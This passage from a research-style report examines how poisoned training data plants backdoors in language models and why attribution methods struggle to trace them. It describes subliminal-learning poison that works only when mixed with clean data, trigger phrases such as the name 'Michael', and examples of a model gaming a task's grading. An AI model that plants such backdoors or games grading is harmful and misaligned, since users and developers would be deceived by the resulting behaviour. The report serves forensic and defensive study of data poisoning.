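Finding an unknown trigger phrase is harder. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 language models with backdoors and tried to recover the triggers without the training data or a clean model for comparison. Three gradient-based search methods never found a trigger. They found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons, which an investigator could easily mistake for the real trigger. Testing about 24,000 candidate tokens did find the trigger when the backdoor was effective,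 but Hughes and colleagues had included the real trigger among the candidates.

### Pretraining data

The published tests of RepT, SimpleLoRIF and Concept Influence all use fine-tuning data. The largest, on Tulu 3, covered fewer than a million examples, a small fraction of a pretraining dataset. There is some work on tracing pretraining data. Reddy and colleagues mention that Vetter and colleagues (2026) traced features linked to emergent misalignment to pretraining documents, and Paulo and colleagues cite a 2025 method for tracing facts. But neither involved searching for a few hundred documents that an attacker had hidden. The studies of pretraining poison by Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues examined how to plant backdoors, not how to trace them.

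The computation may be less of an obstacle than it seems. With a 600-million-parameter model, eight H100 GPUs could process 260 million documents in about 12 days at the speed SimpleLoRIF reached on Tulu 3. The stored results would take up about 1.9 TB if each of the four blocks has seven matrices, as is common. Using the 13-billion-parameter model that had failed would take roughly eight months on the same GPUs, or much less on the larger clusters that AI companies own.

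Accuracy is the greater problem. Even if the ranking placed all 250 poisoned documents above 99.99% of the clean ones, about 26,000 clean documents could still score as highly, so only around 1% of the top-ranked documents would be poisoned. An investigator might narrow these down by looking for a shared phrase, website or upload date. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter applied before training would instead need near-perfect recall, because the few poisoned documents it missed might be enough for the attack.

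Confirming a suspicion is expensive too, because the direct test is to pretrain the model again without the suspected documents. A cheaper test may be possible because the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant across model sizes. If 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a model of 600 million parameters as well as in one of 13 billion, the investigator could pretrain two small models, one with the suspected documents and one without, and try the trigger on both. If it worked only on the model trained with the documents, that would be strong evidence that they planted the backdoor. If it worked on neither, that would be weaker evidence that the documents are harmless, because Hu and colleagues found that their backdoors worked much less often in smaller models.

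## Poison that works only in combination with other data

An influence score gives each training example its own number. To judge a supplier's whole delivery, an investigator usually adds the numbers up:

I(S) = Σ I(z), over every example z in the group S

This assumes that an example has the same effect whatever else is in the training data. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the assumption comes from the approximation behind influence functions, not from training itself. The city's 250 doctored photographs violate this assumption, because removing any one of them changes almost nothing but removing all of them fixes the model. The assumption fails more seriously when poison needs harmless data to work, since an investigator may then blame the wrong supplier.

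### How far off the sum can be

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which training has set to 1, and the loss on the failure is ½θ². Removing either of two nearly identical photographs would raise θ by 1, and removing both would raise it by 2. Each photograph's score is the slope of the loss at θ = 1, which is 1, times the change in θ from removing it, so each scores 1 and the pair scores 2. But removing both raises the loss from 0.5 to 4.5, an increase of 4. The pair's score is only half the actual increase because the loss gets steeper as θ rises.

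Heo and colleagues correct for this by adding the term

½ ΔᵀH_fΔ

where Δ is the total of the parameter changes from removing each example, and H_f is the Hessian of the loss on the failure. In the example, Δ is 2 and H_f is 1, so the term is 2 and the estimate becomes 4, which is exactly right.

They tested the correction by removing groups of similar examples from the training data of six small models and retraining. For handwritten digits, the plain sums ranked the groups in nearly the right order, but for harder datasets their correlation with the true order was close to zero. The extra term raised the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67. These tests measured ordinary accuracy and did not involve poison.

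Heo and colleagues also prove that, for a simple classifier, similar examples partly duplicate each other if they have the same label but can reinforce each other if their labels differ. A doctored stop sign labelled "speed limit" and an ordinary one labelled "stop" are roughly a pair of the second kind.

### Clean data that completes a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poison that did little or nothing until they mixed it with clean data. The title refers to homeopathy's claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

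Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of traits that the Phantom Transfer attack relies on. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of integers, so the poison contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it everyday questions, it never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

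More training does not explain the difference. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture took, the lists still had no effect, and 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German answers. Removing the name from the data also eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried.

The table includes three other kinds of poison. The percentages show how often the trained model misbehaved when the trigger was present.

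| Experiment | Poison alone | Poison with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming a test, Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits, small classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the second row, the poison was 600 answers to Michael that gave obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. With 20,000 current bird names added for other users, the model began to answer Michael's questions on other subjects like someone from the 19th century. This was not subliminal learning, because the 600 answers came straight from the book. The 71.9% is probably too high, because another language model scored the answers leniently. When a person checked 220 answers that the scoring model had counted in a similar experiment with a different model, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century character.

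The poison in the third row consisted of examples of the model gaming a task's grading under an instruction that openly asked for this. The percentages are the rates of harmful answers to unrelated questions under the same instruction. The untrained model already gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time, so the effect is much smaller than in the other rows. The rate also depended on the kind of clean data, and was 15.7% with ordinary answers to similar tasks, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems.

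The image experiment is closest to the city's case. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, none with the patch. When they put the patch on new pictures of those four digits, the network read 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 ordinary pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data, it read 60.5% as 7. Adding the same number of ordinary pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead gave 6.2%, so the clean data strengthened the attack only when it showed the same digits as the poison.

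On the digits 0 to 4, the patch nearly always worked, with or without clean data. But without clean data, the network also read 83.5% of the unmarked pictures of these digits as 7, which any owner would notice. The clean pictures corrected those errors and left a backdoor that only the patch could activate. In the city, the honest suppliers' photographs of ordinary stop signs probably help hide the backdoor in a similar way. Without them, the network might misread most stop signs, and the acceptance tests would reveal the problem.

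Poison does not always need other data to work. Gemma 3, a smaller language model, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. A dataset of risky financial advice also made Qwen3-8B misbehave without any clean data. Apart from the digit classifier, all the experiments involved fine-tuning two small language models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

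### Why the clean examples matter

The number lists have two relevant features, the task and the name. The table counts the lists that carry the trait, meaning traces of the instruction to answer in German.

| Lists | Number task | Michael | With the trait | Without the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Yes | Yes | 5,000 | 0 |
| Clean | Yes | No | 0 | 100,000 |

In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the trait could be linked to either. The clean lists contain the task 100,000 times without the trait, which rules out the task and leaves only the name as the explanation.

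Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, a fit that penalises large coefficients. The model credits a share b_task of the trait to the task and a share b_name to the name. If the clean lists match the poisoned ones in everything but the name and the trait, it chooses the shares that make

n_p(1 − b_task − b_name)² + n_c b_task² + a b_task² + c b_name²

as small as possible, where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean lists. The first two terms measure how badly the shares fit the data, and the last two are the penalties. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a, because a single name is a weak signal in the network compared with a whole task, and relying on it takes a bigger change. An everyday question from Michael contains the name but no number task, so the amount of German depends only on

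b_name = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

Their illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, b_name is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or 0.03, and b_task is 0.96. The model has learned the trait but associates it with number lists. With 100,000 clean lists, b_name rises to 0.76 and b_task falls to 0.01.

Measurements inside the networks fit this account. Clarke and colleagues found that the instruction to answer in German moves the activations 736 units in a particular direction. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, questions from Michael moved the activations 100 units in that direction, and questions from other users moved them 51. In a model trained on the mixture, questions from Michael moved them 600 units, and questions from other users about 30. However, the regression cannot explain why Gemma 3 learned the backdoor from poison alone, and Clarke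 and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

The regression also shows that a sum of influence scores can greatly underestimate a group's effect. With 100,000 clean lists, removing one changes b_name so little that their scores for it add up to only 0.009, although removing them all would lower b_name from 0.76 to 0.03. An investigator who trusted the sum would conclude that the clean lists had no effect. The correction by Heo and colleagues would barely change this result, because it still adds up the parameter changes from removing single examples.

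### Cause and blame

Suppose one firm supplied the city's chatbot project with the 5,000 lists for Michael and another supplied the 100,000 clean lists. The city retrains the model twice, leaving out one firm's data each time, and the German answers disappear both times. Poison Forensics keeps a group under suspicion if unlearning it weakens the failure, so it might also fail to clear the clean lists.

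Shapley values would divide the credit equally between the two firms. Whichever lists are added to the training data first, poisoned or clean, add nothing, and the other lists then add 72 percentage points, so each firm averages 36 over the two orders.

That reasonably describes what caused the backdoor, since neither dataset produced it alone, but it would be a bad way to assign blame. The firm with the clean lists delivered what the city had ordered and could not have known what the other firm would send. Responsibility depends on what a supplier did, what it knew and what it should have checked, and retraining a model does not measure any of these.

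For this purpose, replacing each delivery is a better experiment than removing it. The backdoor should survive if the city replaces the clean lists with ordinary lists from another honest firm, but disappear if it replaces the lists for Michael with honest ones. This compares each delivery with what the city should have received, which is closer to the question of who did something wrong.

Results from Clarke and colleagues partly support the idea. In the bird experiment, Qwen3-8B adopted the 19th-century character with several different sets of ordinary bird names, at rates between 40% and 78%. When the researchers replaced Gemma 3's clean lists with random numbers, the model still answered Michael in German 38% to 46% of the time, compared with 88% to 98% with the original lists. But random numbers produced no consistent effect in Qwen3-8B, so the replacement has to be close to the original,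 or an honest firm could look guilty.

Even a clear result would identify the bad delivery without establishing who was to blame. The firm that sent the poisoned lists may have passed them on unknowingly. Clarke and colleagues also describe how the problem could arise without an attacker, when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialised models and one of those has an unintended trait. The firm with the clean lists, meanwhile, could be an accomplice that supplied the contrast on purpose. Its files might be identical to an honest firm's, so inspecting them alone would not expose it.

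### Possible replies

The poisoned lists look harmless and have no effect when tested alone, so checking each delivery separately is not enough. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass safety screening. After data filters failed to stop Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues recommended combining provenance records with audits of whole datasets and of the finished model.

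The city could test deliveries together. For two deliveries, A and B, it would train models on neither, on each alone and on both, and calculate

interaction = both − A alone − B alone + neither

For the number lists, this is 72 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 72 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues made essentially this comparison, but they already knew the trigger and which lists were poisoned. Twenty suppliers form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups, so the city would have to narrow its list of suspects first. It would also need an observed failure to replay, because a model with this backdoor behaves normally until someone mentions Michael.

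Paulo and colleagues sorted their examples of bad career advice into tenths by influence score and trained a model on each. The most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misaligned answers than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points fewer. The scores are therefore informative about groups as well as single examples. But every tenth consisted of bad advice, so the experiment could not test whether good advice would have strengthened the effect. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot detect such interactions.

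Another approach is to score whole subsets directly. InfoLoss, the method in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, measures how much more uncertain a prediction becomes when a subset is missing. The full calculation accounts for the rest of the training data, which takes a lot of computation. A faster version uses only the examples in the subset. It avoids counting near-copies twice, but it could easily miss poison that depends on clean data outside the subset.

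Comparing whole datasets might reveal differences that no single example shows. In a related experiment, Clarke and colleagues used a teacher model that was misaligned only towards Michael. 23% of its replies to him met their formatting rules, compared with 77% of its replies to others. They did not build a detector from this difference, and the city could see it only if it also received the rejected replies. The German experiment had no such warning sign, as its teacher's replies met the rules slightly more often than the original model's.

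Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising anything that identifies a source, such as a template or a tag, before mixing data from different suppliers. They have not tested this as a defence, although the effect disappeared when they removed the names. The city could remove user names from its conversations and crop the corners of its photographs, but any trigger that is part of the content would remain.
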